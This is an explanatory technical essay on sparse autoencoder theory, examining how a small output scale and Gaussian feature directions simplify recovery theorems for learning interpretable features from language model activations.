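# Simplifying assumptions in theories of how sparse autoencoders learn: small output scale, Gaussian features and smooth ReLU

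## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is its training hard to analyse?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Later layers use the information in this vector to predict the next word. The SAE reconstructs the vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. If training goes well, each entry stands for one recognisable concept. Mathematics can partly explain whether training will go well, but the existing proofs cover only simplified versions of the data, the network and the training rule.

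### Why activations need decomposing

The individual coordinates of an activation vector rarely have a single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes many units of language models as polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The survey credits Elhage and others (2022) with the likely explanation, superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space (a feature direction) rather than to its own coordinate.

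A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model uses n > d feature directions, some must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. This is workable because features are sparse, meaning that only a few of a very large number of concepts are relevant to any given token. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that this picture of activations leads naturally to dictionary learning, an older family of methods that model data as sparse combinations of learned components. The SAE is one such method, implemented as a neural network.

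### The network and its loss

In the form that matters here, the output of an SAE with M hidden units is

f(x) = Σ a_m w_m φ(w_m·x + b_m), with the sum running over m = 1, …, M.

The input x is an activation vector with d entries. The SAE has M hidden units, where M is normally much larger than d. From here on, "neuron" means one of these hidden units, not a unit of the language model. Neuron m has a weight vector w_m, also with d entries, and the dot product w_m·x measures how far x extends in the direction of w_m. The bias b_m is a single number, typically negative, that acts as a threshold. The sum w_m·x + b_m is the neuron's pre-activation, which the activation function φ turns into the neuron's activation. The usual choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output scale a_m multiplies the neuron's contribution to the reconstruction.

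In this formula w_m appears twice. Inside φ it detects a direction, and outside φ it supplies that direction to the output. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) uses these shared or "tied" weights, whereas the standard design that Shu and colleagues describe has separate encoder and decoder matrices. The full formula also contains a pre-bias, a vector that the network subtracts from x at the start and adds back at the end to centre the data.

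Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the reconstruction loss, ½‖f(x) − x‖², averaged over many activation vectors. Nothing in this loss limits how many neurons are active at once, so practitioners add some device that does:

- An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the total activation to the loss. It pushes small activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that ought to be large.
- TopK keeps the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.
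- JumpReLU passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise.

Chen and colleagues take another route and adjust the biases until each neuron is active on a chosen fraction of the data.

### A data model with a right answer

Checking whether an SAE has found the right features requires data whose features are known. Real activations come with no such labels, so theorists use a model of the data, usually X = HV. Here X is a matrix with one data point per row, V is a matrix whose n rows are the feature directions v₁, …, v_n, and H holds the coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature is present in each data point. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, illustrate this with a sentence about a detective who finds a muddy footprint near a broken window. At some token, the activation vector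 is a mixture of a "muddy footprint" direction and a "broken window" direction, each with its own coefficient. Most coefficients are zero, and none are negative, on the grounds that the reverse of a concept's direction would represent something quite different.

A small example has three features in two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The table lists three data points and their dot products with each feature direction.

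| Coefficients (row of H) | Data point (row of X) | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (−1, 0) | −1, 0.5, 0.5 |

The dot products can differ from the coefficients. In the top row, v₂ has coefficient 1, but its dot product with the data point is zero because the overlap between v₁ and v₂ cancels v₂'s own contribution. Consequently, an SAE can reconstruct badly even when all its feature directions are right, because its coefficient estimates are wrong. For example, if an SAE has three ReLU neurons with weights v₁, v₂ and v₃, output scales of one and biases of zero, only the v₁ neuron is active on the top data point, and the network returns (1.5, 0) instead of (1.5, 0.87).

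The theory distinguishes directions from coefficients throughout. The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* calls them candidate feature directions and candidate feature activations. Chen and colleagues define feature recovery in terms of directions only. For every v_i, at least one neuron must end up pointing almost exactly along it. A recovery theorem therefore does not guarantee that the neuron's activation equals the true coefficient.

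Even with V known, the coefficients need not be unique. The three directions in the example sum to zero, so the coefficients (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) all produce the same data point. Sparsity excludes (3, 2, 1) and non-negativity excludes (1, 0, −1), so both conditions are needed to single out (2, 1, 0). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that, in general, several sparse codes can represent one observation equally well under a fixed dictionary, and that the problem is worse when the dictionary is learned too. In that case, two ambiguities always remain, because the product HV stays the same if the features are reordered or if a feature vector is doubled and its coefficients halved. Theorems are therefore stated in terms of matching directions up to order, ignoring length.

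### Where the loss is lowest and where training goes

Another network for the same example has four neurons pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), again with scales of one and biases of zero. It reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly and never has more than two neurons active. One neuron happens to match v₁, but the nearest neurons to v₂ and v₃ are 30 degrees off. Even so, its reconstruction loss is lower than that of the network with the correct directions. It activates so few neurons only because the space has two dimensions. In a thousand dimensions, the same construction would keep about a thousand neurons active on a typical input, and a sparsity constraint would rule it out.

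The problem persists in larger settings. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show for a simplified loss without biases that some solutions reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. Results of this kind describe the parameter settings at which the loss is lowest, but not how training would reach them. Dorrell's theory also describes the minimum. He derives conditions that optimal features must satisfy in an ideal form of dictionary learning, where the code for each data point can take any non-negative value. A standard SAE has to compute its code with one linear map followed by ReLU, so it may be unable to reach that ideal.

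Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A theory of dynamics describes where those steps lead, which need not be the global minimum. Tang and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features and two neurons, in which one neuron responds to both features and outputs their average while the other never activates. A perfect solution exists, with one neuron for each feature, but the gradient at the bad configuration is zero, so gradient descent that begins there stays there. It is harder to establish how often such traps matter. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues from a simplified case that the SAE loss may have many poor local minima, but we cannot infer from their number how likely a random start is to lead to one.

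Experiments on synthetic data suggest that the gap can be wide. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on data built from 256 features in 64 dimensions. Across 200 runs in ten settings, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no run recovered all the features. In the best setting, only 3.6% of them had a neuron of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The learned codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, much like the four-neuron network above. Doubling the length of training in one setting barely changed the result. Plascencia leaves open whether the cause lies in the path that optimisation takes, the limits of a one-step encoder, the finite sample or the objective itself. Chen and colleagues, however, report full recovery of 128 synthetic features in 42 dimensions, using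 a much wider network (8,192 neurons) and their own training rule.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give formal conditions under which an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will learn the same features as one trained on all of it. Both runs must share one underlying objective, and the loss on the sample must approach the loss on the whole distribution. Training must also approach the optimum, which is a condition on the dynamics, and all optima must contain the same features up to reordering, which is a condition on the loss minimum. Their experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B show that SAEs can reconstruct about equally well without learning the same features. SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as a reference trained on 500 million, but for one common architecture only 29% of the features strictly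 matched those of the reference. At 5 million tokens, the figure was 2%. These percentages measure agreement between runs, and two runs could agree on features that are wrong.

### What stands in the way of a proof

Chen and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, a simplified form of SAE training recovers every feature from a random start. This recovery theorem needs its assumptions to avoid difficulties that an unsimplified proof would have to handle.

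The neurons affect one another's training because the gradient for each one depends on the reconstruction error x − f(x), and f(x) is a sum over all M neurons. Once some neuron reproduces v₁ well, the error contains less of v₁, and the gradients of all the others change. Chen and colleagues train SAEs with about 66,000 neurons on real activations, so an exact account would have to follow about 66,000 interacting weight vectors. Letting the output scale shrink towards zero removes f(x) from the error, which removes the interaction.

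The data also makes training hard to analyse. A neuron receives a gradient mainly from the inputs on which it is active, so predicting the next step requires knowing how w_m·x is distributed over the data. Nobody has a formula for this distribution in a real language model. After the first step, w_m also depends on the data, so a formula that works at the start of training may soon fail. If the feature directions are Gaussian, the distribution is approximately known for a limited number of steps.

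The activation function also makes training hard to analyse. The slope of ReLU changes abruptly from zero to one when the pre-activation crosses zero, so a tiny change in a weight vector can switch a data point's contribution to the gradient on or off. With JumpReLU the output itself jumps, and its derivative with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, so practitioners use pseudo-derivatives, which are smooth substitutes used only when computing gradients. With TopK, whether a neuron is active depends on the pre-activations of all the other neurons. A smooth substitute for ReLU avoids the abrupt change in slope and keeps each neuron's activation a function of its own pre-activation.

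Finally, ordinary training changes the weights, biases and scales together, and each affects how the others change. A change in b_m alters the set of inputs that activate the neuron, and therefore the gradient for w_m. Updating w_m then shifts the pre-activations, which alters that set again. With ReLU, the parameters are also partly redundant. Multiplying w_m and b_m by 2 and dividing a_m by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss does not determine the length of w_m. Chen and colleagues hold the biases and scales fixed and rescale every weight vector to length one after each step, so their analysis only has to track the vectors' directions.

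## What does a small output scale remove, and how much does it matter?

In the recovery theorem, Chen and colleagues give every neuron the same output scale a and let a shrink to zero. This removes the interaction between neurons, and they call the resulting dynamics decoupled. Decoupled neurons cannot divide the features among themselves, so the proof needs an enormous network, and in this respect the theorem is more pessimistic than real training. Decoupling also removes wrong solutions in which ordinary training can get stuck, which makes the theorem more optimistic on that point.

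### The gradient for one neuron

For one data point, let u = w_m·x + b be the pre-activation of neuron m, and let r = x − f(x) be the residual, the part of x that the network fails to reconstruct. Because w_m appears both inside and outside φ, differentiating the loss ½‖f(x) − x‖² produces two terms, and the downhill direction for w_m is

a [ φ(u) r + φ'(u) (w_m·r) x ],

where φ' is the slope of the activation function. Both terms contain the factor a, so a tiny output scale would normally mean tiny steps. Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the gradient by a. What remains depends on a only through f(x), which is itself proportional to a. As a goes to zero, f(x) vanishes and r becomes x. Summing over the data gives

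g_m = Σ [ φ(w_m·x + b) + φ'(w_m·x + b) (w_m·x) ] x.

The update to w_m no longer depends on the other neurons' weights. Each training step adds a multiple of g_m to w_m and rescales the result to length one.

Expanding the loss shows exactly what the limit discards. For one data point the loss equals

½‖x‖² − x·f(x) + ½‖f(x)‖².

The term ½‖x‖² is constant. The term −x·f(x) equals −a Σ (w_m·x) φ(w_m·x + b), to which each neuron contributes separately. Neurons interact only through ½‖f(x)‖², which equals ½a² times the sum of (w_m·w_k) φ_m φ_k over all pairs of neurons m and k, where φ_m is the activation of neuron m. The m = k terms in this sum penalize each neuron's own squared activation. Because ½‖f(x)‖² is proportional to a², it is negligible when a is small compared with −x·f(x), which is proportional to a.

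In the limit, then, each neuron climbs its own copy of one objective,

J(w) = Σ (w·x) φ(w·x + b),

over all vectors w of length one. Differentiating J gives back g_m. The objective rewards directions in which a few data points have very large projections, and the negative bias is what makes rarity count.

In one set of simulations by Chen and colleagues, the data has n = 384 features in d = 100 dimensions, and each data point contains s = 3 of them with coefficient 1/√3. Their training rule, Bias Adaptation, adjusts biases to make neurons active on a fraction p = 0.01 of the data. In the theorem's setting, the projections w·x roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so p = 0.01 corresponds to b = −2.33. The theorem assumes feature directions with independent standard normal entries, so each is about √d = 10 long, and a data point that contains the feature extends about 10/√3 = 5.77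 along it.

With ReLU, a random direction scores 0.01 on J per data point. A feature direction averages roughly 0.165, about 16 times as much, because the 0.8% of data points that contain the feature each contribute 5.77 × (5.77 − 2.33), or about 20. With a bias of zero, the feature direction would score 0.76 and a random one 0.5, so the feature would barely stand out.

The previous section's example of three features in the plane shows how the limit removes wrong solutions. Four neurons along the coordinate axes reconstruct every point perfectly, although only one of them matches a feature. The residual r is zero everywhere, so the ordinary gradient is also zero and training that starts there stays there. The decoupled rule uses x in place of r. If each data point contains one feature with coefficient one and all three features are equally common, the neuron at (0, 1) turns 30 degrees to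 v₂, the neuron at (0, −1) turns 30 degrees to v₃, and the neuron at (1, 0) stays on v₁, so the rule recovers all three features. The remaining neuron, at (−1, 0), is balanced between v₂ and v₃.

Tang and colleagues describe solutions that reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. Ordinary training stays at such a solution once it reaches it, because the residual is zero. In the small-scale limit, the gradient does not depend on how good the reconstruction is, so the neurons generally keep moving. A recovery theorem proved in this limit therefore does not have to rule these solutions out, and it is no evidence that ordinary training avoids them.

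### Where the device comes from

Chen and colleagues describe the small output scale as a common paradigm and cite two papers on supervised learning as examples. Both papers study single-index models, in which the input is a Gaussian vector z and the label depends on z only through its projection onto one unknown direction θ*. A network with one hidden layer has to find θ* from labelled examples.

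*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) splits the gradient of the squared loss for one neuron into two parts. The first correlates the label with the slope of the neuron's output and holds all the information about the target. The second comes from the network's own output, and computing it requires no labels. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops the second part by making the second-layer weight small and dividing the gradient by it. Three of these authors also worked on the recovery theorem for SAEs, which uses the same step.

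The remaining problem is simple enough to analyse exactly. In the single-index calculation, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to (θ·θ*)^(k−1), where θ is the neuron's weight vector and k, the generative exponent, measures how hard the label function is to learn. A random starting vector in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with θ*, so for k = 3 and d = 100 the useful part starts at about 1% of its full strength. Ordinary minibatch training needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples before a single step improves on a random guess. The useful part of the gradient is similarly weak at the start in the SAE theorem, but the theorem relies on more neurons rather than more examples.

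The analogy between the two settings is imperfect. Duplicate neurons do no harm in a single-index model, which has only one direction to find, but an SAE has n directions to find, and duplicates leave some of them uncovered. In an SAE, the discarded term f(x) also reflects which features the network can already reconstruct, whereas in the supervised problem it contains no information about the target.

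Once the hidden layer has aligned with θ*, Lee and colleagues train the second-layer weights so that the network predicts the labels accurately. The SAE theorem has no corresponding phase. It keeps the output scale at its limiting value of zero and covers training only until the directions are right.

### Why independent neurons need a wide network

If neurons do not interact, nothing pushes a neuron towards a feature that the others have not learned. Each feature is therefore learned only if some neuron happens to start in a favourable position for it, and the proof makes the network very wide to guarantee that every feature has such a neuron.

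The dot product between a random unit vector and a Gaussian feature direction is approximately a standard normal number. The largest of K such numbers is about √(2 log K), where log is the natural logarithm. Chen and colleagues randomly divide the M neurons into n groups of M/n, assign one group to each feature, and pick from each group the neuron best aligned with that group's feature. This neuron's dot product with its feature v_i is then close to √(2 log(M/n)).

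The chosen neuron must also be poorly aligned with every other feature. The proof bounds its dot products with them by roughly 2√(log n). A neuron's alignment with its own feature can exceed this bound only if M is larger than n³, about 57 million for n = 384.

How large the alignment has to be depends on the bias. On a data point that contains v_i with coefficient h, the feature contributes h√(2 log(M/n)) to the neuron's projection. If this contribution is to lift the pre-activation above zero by itself, it has to exceed |b|. Rearranging gives

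M ≥ n exp(b²/2h²),

which is the theorem's width condition apart from a small correction. With s equally strong features per data point, h = 1/√s. Chen and colleagues then use a standard approximation for the tail of the normal distribution, which replaces exp(−b²/2) with p, and the condition becomes

M ≥ n p^(−s).

For n = 384, s = 3 and p = 0.01, this gives 384 × 10⁶, or about 3.8 × 10⁸ neurons, which is a million per feature. Each additional feature per data point multiplies the requirement by 100. In the same setting, the simulations recover features with about a thousand neurons.

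The larger figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and it ignores factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, which are not small at n = 384. For example, the tail approximation exp(−b²/2) gives 0.067 at b = −2.33, where the actual tail probability is 0.01. Putting b directly into the original form of the condition gives about 1.3 million neurons, some 300 times fewer. Even that is more than a thousand times the width used in the simulations.

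### How small is small enough?

The theorem takes the limit a → 0, so it does not give a value of a below which neurons are effectively independent. We can roughly estimate this value by calculating how large f(x) is when the weights are random. The calculation below is not from Chen and colleagues.

On any data point, the active neurons are those with a large positive projection onto x, so their weight vectors all lean slightly towards x. The parts of these vectors perpendicular to x point in random directions and largely cancel. The parts along x add up. For ReLU and standard normal projections, the average of (w·x) φ(w·x + b) is exactly p, and ‖x‖² is about d, so

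f(x) ≈ (aMp/d) x.

Neurons are therefore nearly independent at the start if a is much smaller than d/(Mp).

In a network with d = 100, M = 1,024, p = 0.01 and a = 1, the systematic part of f(x) is about 10% of x. It affects training less than one might expect from its size, because it is proportional to x and so shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. There is also a random part, about 15% of the length of x, because only about ten neurons are active on each data point and their perpendicular parts do not cancel completely. A neuron's own output also reduces its gradient by a similar amount. Decoupling is therefore a fair approximation at the start of training, even with an output scale of one.

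This holds only for ReLU neurons that begin with an activation frequency of 1%. In the simulations, Chen and colleagues start every bias at zero, so each neuron is active on half the data. With p = 0.5, the formula gives f(x) ≈ 5x, so the initial output is about five times its target. The residual therefore points away from x, and the gradient has the opposite sign to the one in the theorem. Training must first reduce the output before the decoupled picture can apply, even approximately.

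The systematic part of f(x) also depends on the activation function. Chen and colleagues' version of JumpReLU outputs the whole projection w·x when a neuron is active, whereas ReLU outputs only the excess over the threshold. At an activation frequency of 1%, JumpReLU raises the average of (w·x) φ from 0.01 to 0.072, and the systematic part from 10% of x to 74%. For their SAEs trained on real activations, with about 66,000 neurons and d = 1,536, the same formulas give a systematic part of about 0.4x with ReLU and 3x with JumpReLU at an output scale of one. Real activations are not Gaussian, so these last two figures are only indicative.

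The limit on a is much stricter at the width the theorem requires. With 3.8 × 10⁸ neurons, a must be well below 0.00003 for the reconstruction to be negligible even before training begins.

### What changes once a neuron has learned a feature

The estimate assumes random weights, so it fails for a neuron that has aligned with a feature. Suppose one neuron points exactly along v, with b = −2.33, and a data point has a component of 5.77 in that direction. The table shows how much of the feature the neuron reproduces and how much it leaves in the residual.

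| Setting | Output along v | Left in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale limit | 0 | 5.77 |
| ReLU, a = 1 | 3.44 | 2.33 |
| JumpReLU, a = 1 | 5.77 | 0 |

In the 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues argue that once the network has learned the feature v, f(x) cancels v's contribution to x, so the residual no longer contains v. The gradients of the other neurons then have almost no correlation with v. No other neuron learns v, which leaves more neurons for the remaining features.

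With their form of JumpReLU, the cancellation is exact in this example. ReLU leaves a shortfall of |b| because it subtracts the threshold from everything it passes on, so 2.33 of the original 5.77, or 40%, stays in the residual. An output scale of about 1.7 would remove this shortfall. So would a weight vector about 1.3 times as long, with the bias scaled to match, since a tied weight vector affects both the activation and the output. The simulations use ReLU with the output scale fixed at one, but their training rule does not fix the weight vector's length at one, so the weights may have grown to compensate.

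The residual also affects how other neurons learn. Suppose a second neuron points partly towards v and is active on the same data point, and the data point's other features contribute nothing to this neuron's projection. Both terms of the second neuron's gradient then shrink in proportion to how much of v is left in the residual. In the small-scale limit, the first neuron does not weaken the pull towards v. With ReLU it reduces the pull to 40% of its full strength, and with JumpReLU to zero. These figures exclude the effect of the second neuron's own output.

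Even with the remaining 40%, two ReLU neurons need not settle on the same feature. If both pointed exactly along v, their combined output would be 6.88, more than the 5.77 that the data point contains. The residual along v would then be negative, and the gradient would penalise the overlap. ReLU therefore weakens the mechanism that Chen and colleagues describe but does not eliminate it.

### What the simulations show about width

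Chen and colleagues report that with a = 1 their SAEs can recover all features at a far smaller width than the theorem requires. They say these runs used widths of at most 3n, or 1,152 neurons for 384 features, and attribute the gap to interaction between neurons. In the 2025 version, they list this as a limitation of the theory, under a heading about the overlooked benefits of neuron correlation, and leave the analysis of those benefits as an open question. In the corresponding passage of the 2026 version, they omit that paragraph and mention only that decoupling makes the analysis tractable.

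The comparison is between a simulation and a formula, not between two simulations that differ only in a. The simulations also differ from the theorem by using ReLU instead of a smooth activation function, the adaptive optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient steps, and biases that start at zero and fall gradually. Any of these differences might reduce the width that training needs.

The falling bias is a particularly plausible cause. The width condition comes from requiring a neuron's initial alignment to exceed the threshold |b|. When b is zero there is no threshold, so a neuron can begin to turn towards a feature before its bias becomes strongly negative.

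The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, as Chen and colleagues point out when they find recovery at activation frequencies outside their theorem's range. A neuron can clear the threshold with help from the other features in a data point. Among 1,024 random neurons, the one best aligned with a given feature has a dot product of about 3.2 with it. When the feature is present, this adds about 1.9 to the neuron's projection, short of the 2.33 required. But on roughly 30% of the points that contain the feature, the other two features add enough to push the pre-activation above zero. The neuron therefore activates about 30 times as often when the feature is present as it does overall, which may well be enough to move it towards the feature without any interaction.

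However, a simple counting argument shows that neurons that learn independently can be expected to miss some features. If each neuron's final direction depends only on its own random start and the shared data, the neurons land on features independently of one another. Suppose every neuron lands on a feature and all features are equally easy to reach. With n features and M neurons, each feature then has a (1 − 1/n)^M chance of being missed. If some features are easier to reach than others, the average number missed is higher. With 384 features and 1,024 neurons, the chance is about 7%, so the network would miss at least 27 features on average. With 1,152 neurons, it would still miss about 5% of them. It would need about 2,300 neurons to reduce the expected number of missed features to one.

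This bound holds for any bias schedule, activation function or optimiser that treats each neuron separately. If the simulations do reliably recover all 384 features with at most 1,152 neurons, as Chen and colleagues report, then some interaction between neurons must be helping. The bound supports their explanation to that extent, but it gives no reason to think that interaction accounts for the whole gap between a thousand neurons and several hundred million. Recovering every feature in this setting takes at least a few thousand independent neurons, and the theorem proves that a vastly larger number is enough. The true requirement could lie anywhere in between, and simulations with a very small a would show where.

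The simulations also test how the required width M grows with s, the number of features per data point. Chen and colleagues find that the boundary of the successful region is roughly a straight line when they plot log M against s, as the theory predicts, but its slope must be shallower than predicted. Near-complete recovery of 384 features takes at least 384 neurons, and the largest width tested is 1,152, so the required width can have grown at most threefold over the whole range of s in which recovery was nearly complete. The formula predicts growth by a factor of 15 for each additional feature per data point, or by a factor of 100 after the tail approximation.

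Other conclusions of the theorem seem to depend less on decoupling. In a larger simulation with 65,536 features, about 262,000 neurons and a = 1, recovery succeeds when the activation frequency is below a limit that rises in proportion to d, roughly as the theorem predicts. This happens even though the network has only four neurons per feature, far fewer than the theorem's width condition requires.

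Interaction between neurons does not guarantee that they recover the features either. The neurons in Plascencia's experiments also shared a reconstruction error, yet very few features got a neuron of their own. Those SAEs used an L1 penalty instead of a target activation frequency, among other differences, so the two sets of experiments do not isolate the effect of interaction. They do show that we cannot treat interaction simply as a benefit that the theory leaves out.

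### What a decoupled theory cannot describe

A small output scale most obviously removes reconstruction. In the limit, f(x) is zero, so the loss stays at ½‖x‖² whatever directions the neurons learn. The theorem therefore cannot predict the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity that practitioners usually use to compare SAEs. One could try to add a second phase of training that fits the output scales after the directions have settled, as in the supervised work, but that phase would need its own analysis. If many neurons had converged on one feature, their scales would have to add up to the right total, and the loss would not determine how to divide that total among identical neurons.

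A small output scale also removes shrinkage, the L1 penalty's tendency to make large activations too small. Chen and colleagues see a related effect when they train SAEs on activations from layer 26 of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Switching from ReLU to JumpReLU makes almost no difference to the TopK and L1 methods but clearly improves Group Bias Adaptation, the version of their training rule in which groups of neurons have different target frequencies. They explain that with ReLU, a lower bias also lowers the output, so more neurons must be active to compensate. In a theory where the output is always zero, lowering the bias can't reduce the output, so this effect doesn't arise.

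The theory also cannot describe competition, in which the features that some neurons have already learned change what the others learn. In the small-scale limit, a neuron has the same gradient whether or not other neurons have already learned its feature, so the order in which neurons learn doesn't matter. Competition can help by suppressing duplicates. It can also do harm when features often occur together, because one neuron may then take over part of another's feature (absorption) or merge the two features (hedging).

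Some training methods create competition that a small output scale would not remove. With TopK, neurons compete to be active, so each neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons even when f(x) is zero. An L1 penalty, however, is a sum over separate neurons, so the small-scale limit still decouples them if the penalty shrinks in proportion to a.

Decoupling also supports the extension of Chen and colleagues' theorem on Group Bias Adaptation to several groups of neurons. They prove the theorem for a single group with a shared activation frequency, then apply the same analysis to each group separately. This is valid in the limit of small output scale, where the groups do not affect one another. At an ordinary output scale, all groups share one residual, so a feature that a frequently active group has learned is partly or wholly missing from the error that trains the rest. This could help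 the less frequently active groups by directing them to other features, or hinder them by removing part of a feature they would have learned better. The outcome depends on the interaction between groups, which the proof leaves out. Mean-field theories keep some of that interaction by tracking the distribution of all the neurons' weights, and neural-tangent theories keep it by treating the network as approximately linear around its starting weights.

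## What does it mean to assume Gaussian features, and does the result depend on it?

With a small output scale, no neuron affects another, but how each neuron trains still depends on the unknown feature directions. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the feature matrix V is Gaussian, with each entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each feature is then equally likely to point in any direction, and features overlap only by chance, which lets Chen and colleagues predict how often a neuron activates at each step. The experiments they offer as evidence of robustness barely test this assumption, and some plausible departures from it would change what a neuron learns.

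### Four things that can be Gaussian

Theories of autoencoders use the word "Gaussian" for four different things:

- **Feature directions.** Chen and colleagues draw V at random once and then hold it fixed while the data varies. Their theorem covers nearly every V drawn this way, but it makes no promise about any particular V, such as the one a language model acquires in training.
- **Coefficients.** Some theories draw the strength of each feature from a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues also give a simplified version of the recovery theorem, in which each data point contains s randomly chosen features, all with a coefficient of exactly 1/√s.
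- **Whole inputs.** In the single-index models of the previous section, the input vector itself is normal and contains no hidden features.
- **Pre-activations.** In the recovery theorem, w·x + b is approximately normal. This is a consequence of the Gaussian V and not a further assumption.

Gaussian feature directions do not make the data Gaussian. With n = 384 features and s = 3 per data point, the data can take only about 9.4 million values, one for each choice of three features. Along most directions, the projections of these points look Gaussian. Along a feature direction, however, the 0.8% of points that contain the feature stand out, with projections of about 5.77 when d = 100.

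### Why Gaussian coefficients can hide the features

Suppose instead that all n coefficients of every data point were independent and standard normal, so that every feature was always present to some degree. No method could then recover V. Each data point is Vᵀh, where h is its vector of coefficients. Applying any rotation Q to h leaves its distribution unchanged, so the feature matrices V and QV produce the same distribution of data.

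We could recover only the d × d matrix VᵀV from the data. For the three features spaced evenly around a circle in the first section, this matrix is 1.5 times the identity. Turning all three features by 30 degrees gives the same matrix, and so does replacing them with two perpendicular features of length 1.22. The matrix therefore doesn't determine even the number of features. For n = 384 and d = 100, V has 38,400 unknown entries, but VᵀV has only 5,050 independent entries.

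Sparsity breaks this symmetry, because rotating a sparse coefficient vector usually makes it dense. Sparse data therefore contains information about the features, but training may not use it. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* for an autoencoder whose hidden units output only the sign of a projection and whose decoder is linear. The network has no more hidden units than inputs, and the features are the coordinate axes, so there is no superposition. Each coordinate is non-zero with probability q, and the non-zero values are normally distributed.

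In high dimensions, gradient descent on this sparse data follows the same path as on dense normal data, and the encoder ends up as a random rotation unrelated to the axes. This happens because a random weight vector spreads its weight over many coordinates, so the data's projection onto it is a sum of many small contributions. Once we fix which coordinates are non-zero, this sum is normal, and its variance is nearly the same whichever coordinates they are. The signs of the projections therefore contain almost no information about the sparsity.

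The rotation has a lower loss than an encoder aligned with the axes, so training has not become stuck at a poor solution here. For a network with as many hidden units as inputs, Kögler and colleagues put the rotation's error at 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, whatever the value of q. The aligned encoder has an error of 1 − 2q/π, which is 0.81 for q = 0.3. Adding a trained nonlinearity after the decoder reduces the error on sparse normal data, but the encoder weights keep the same structure as for dense data. The network can therefore use sparsity to reconstruct better without finding the features.

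The distribution of the non-zero values also matters. If they all have the same size and random signs, the error of the axis-aligned encoder falls to 1 − q, which is lower than the rotation's error when q exceeds 2/π, about 0.64. In simulations with 200 inputs, training ended at a random rotation for q = 0.3 and at the axes for q = 0.7. For q = 0.8, the error fell to the rotation's level, stayed there for a while and then dropped to that of the axes. Recovery in this setting requires most coordinates to be non-zero, whereas SAEs are based on the assumption that most are zero.

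These results do not carry over directly to SAEs. A sign is the same for a projection of 0.1 as for one of 10, whereas an SAE neuron with a negative bias responds only to large projections, where features stand out. In both theories, a random neuron's projections look Gaussian even when the data is sparse. For Kögler and colleagues this hides the features, while for Chen and colleagues it provides a predictable background against which a feature can be detected.

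### How Gaussian conditioning works

Before training, a neuron's weight vector w₀ is independent of V, so its dot products with the n features, the entries of Vw₀, are approximately independent and standard normal. The projection w₀·x is a linear combination of s of these dot products, with coefficients whose squares sum to one, so it is standard normal too. Adding the bias b gives a pre-activation with distribution N(b, 1), which is why a bias of −2.33 gives an activation frequency of p = 0.01.

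This figure is an average over possible feature matrices. A single neuron's actual frequency typically lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%, because it depends on a finite sample of 384 dot products.

The first training step complicates matters. The gradient is a weighted sum of data points and hence of features, so we can write it as Vᵀu₁, where the n entries of u₁ give the amount of each feature. The new weight vector w₁ combines w₀ with Vᵀu₁. Since w₁ now depends on V, we can't treat the entries of Vw₁ as new random numbers. Gaussian conditioning solves this by separating what training has already used from what it hasn't:

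1. The first step used V in two ways. The vector Vw₀ determined which data points activated the neuron, and Vᵀu₁ determined where the neuron moved.
2. The components of a Gaussian matrix along perpendicular directions are independent. Given Vw₀ and Vᵀu₁, the part of V perpendicular to both w₀ and u₁ still has the distribution of a fresh Gaussian matrix.
3. The vector w₁ splits into a part along w₀ and a new part perpendicular to it. The product of V with the old part is already known. The product with the new part is a fresh normal vector plus a correction along u₁, because the neuron has just moved towards the features in u₁ and overlaps with them more than a random vector would.
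4. Since w₁ has length one, the squared weights on its old and new parts sum to one. Apart from the correction, the entries of Vw₁ are therefore again standard normal, and the pre-activations remain close to N(b, 1).

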